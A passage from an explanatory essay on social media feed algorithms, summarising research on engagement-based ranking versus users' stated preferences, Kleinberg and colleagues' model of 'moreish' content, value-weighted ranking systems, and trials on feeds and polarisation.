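After reading the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose, users felt worse about their political opponents. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but slightly happier. Across all topics, they preferred the algorithm's posts to the most recent ones by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small, but the second is notable because Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking makes people spend more time on the platform.

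The chronological feed also depends on behaviour, because users choose which accounts to follow. So the study compares two kinds of behaviour with each other, as well as comparing behaviour with what people say. Following an account usually takes a moment's thought, while someone can linger on a post without deciding anything.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly 20 posts each user had rated. They scored a post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then filled the feed with the ten highest-scoring posts. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and its posts made readers happier.

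The drop in partisanship was less good for political tolerance than it sounds, because almost all of it came from showing readers fewer posts by their opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People who say they want a friendly feed may partly mean one in which nobody attacks *them*. When the researchers broke ties by favouring posts without such hostility, the feed had much less of it and did not show people more posts from their own side.

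The third feed was drawn from only about 20 posts, around half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked for engagement. Some users might welcome civil posts from political opponents if more were available. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study did not test whether a feed based on stated preferences would keep them satisfied for months.

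### A longer visit can be a worse one

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a platform whose only goal is to benefit its users can still make them worse off. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

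Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. The thoughtful self considers whether the whole visit is worth the time, but can end the visit only when the impulsive self isn't interested. Two formulas give the average length of a visit, measured in posts, and its net benefit to the thoughtful self:

length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

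benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here v is the benefit of a post while the thoughtful self is still interested, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each post, q is the chance that the thoughtful self still wants more, and p is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the rest, when she would rather have left.

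In this invented example, v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The last two feeds both produce visits of nine posts, but one benefits her nine times as much as the other. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If p rises to 0.9 in the moreish feed, the extra posts would harm her more than the first five would benefit her, so she stops visiting. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

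Moreish posts can sometimes be good for her. Suppose that making posts more moreish also makes them better, so that v rises steadily from 2 to 2.8 as p goes from 0 to 1. Her benefit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, but falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8. Making the feed more engaging helps her at first and later harms her, and you can't tell from the length of her visits where the change happens.

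Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of the thoughtful self, much as the program that observed the tempted walker treated her original plan as what she really wanted. This seems reasonable for a user who keeps trying to put her phone down, but less convincing for someone who thinks he ought to be reading about politics and yet is happy, on reflection, to have spent the evening watching cat videos.

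In their model, the thoughtful self also decides whether to visit. An observer who shares their assumption should therefore give more weight to someone deleting her account than to how long her last visit lasted. Her report that the time was wasted is useful too, especially if she keeps coming back. The same report from someone who has never tried to cut down would be weaker evidence.

### Replying to what you reject

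*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with the values expressed in the posts that X selected for them. The researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East that they measured the users' values with a questionnaire and the posts' values with a similar classification. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats, for unclear reasons.

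Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* reports the researchers' explanation that people look for content that fits their values but react to content that offends them. Such a reaction can express a held value. Suppose a user who cares about nature writes an angry reply to a post that mocks conservation. Her reply supports nature, but an algorithm that counts replies will treat it as interest in posts against conservation and show her more of them. The count is accurate, but it doesn't capture why she replied, which the text of her reply would have made clear.

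### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

A platform could let people choose their values instead of inferring them from engagement. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using a newer version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value. The user sets a weight from −1 to 1 for each value, and the program ranks posts by the weighted sum. With caring set to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3. A post that attacks caring scores 0 for it, as does a post unrelated to caring.

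In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for them. One feed kept Twitter's order, and the other was reordered to promote a value that the person had ranked highly in a questionnaire. People identified the reordered feed 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They identified it 90 percent of the time when the value was caring or preserving nature, but only 47 percent of the time when it was "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

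In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73 percent of the time, and those who changed several recognised it 62 percent of the time. People can therefore see some effect of their choices, which they need in order to correct them. Recognising a feed doesn't show that someone prefers it, though, and the experiments did not test whether people would want to keep using theirs.

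For the 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the correlation between their questionnaire scores and their chosen weights averaged only a moderate 0.39, although both are statements and the participants had filled in the questionnaire shortly before. This difference doesn't necessarily make them inconsistent, because someone may care deeply about the safety of society and still not want to read about crime in their feed.

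The order of posts in these people's chosen feeds was almost unrelated to Twitter's order (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. Shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation of about zero, so this result doesn't show that Twitter's order works against those values. Epstein and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that it does.

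Users of another system, *Alexandria* (2025), could choose from 78 values. They re-ranked their feeds almost seven times on average, which let them try out a preference and revise it after seeing the result. They commonly promoted values such as "cheerful", "quality of content" and "imaginative". These describe a pleasant feed more than a good society, so researchers should be careful about treating such settings as a person's moral values.

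Some of what people want from a feed concerns the whole feed rather than any single post. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that belong in an ideal feed. They also judged the diversity and balance of the feed as a whole. A user who wants to hear from both sides might not click on any particular post from her opponents, but would object if all their posts disappeared. Her reactions to individual posts would not reveal this preference, but she could state it in a sentence.

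Other trials have changed feeds to reflect values that researchers chose. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people fewer posts with partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes reduced polarisation, and showing them more increased it. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month trial in which a feed that limited the influence of extreme users reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Together, the trials suggest that a small drop in engagement need not mean users are less satisfied.

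A feed can also change the evidence used to infer someone's values. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, according to Nature Asia. Those with the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on their views or whom they followed, perhaps because they still followed accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. Even deliberate choices about whom to follow and sincere statements of priorities may partly result from what the platform showed people earlier.
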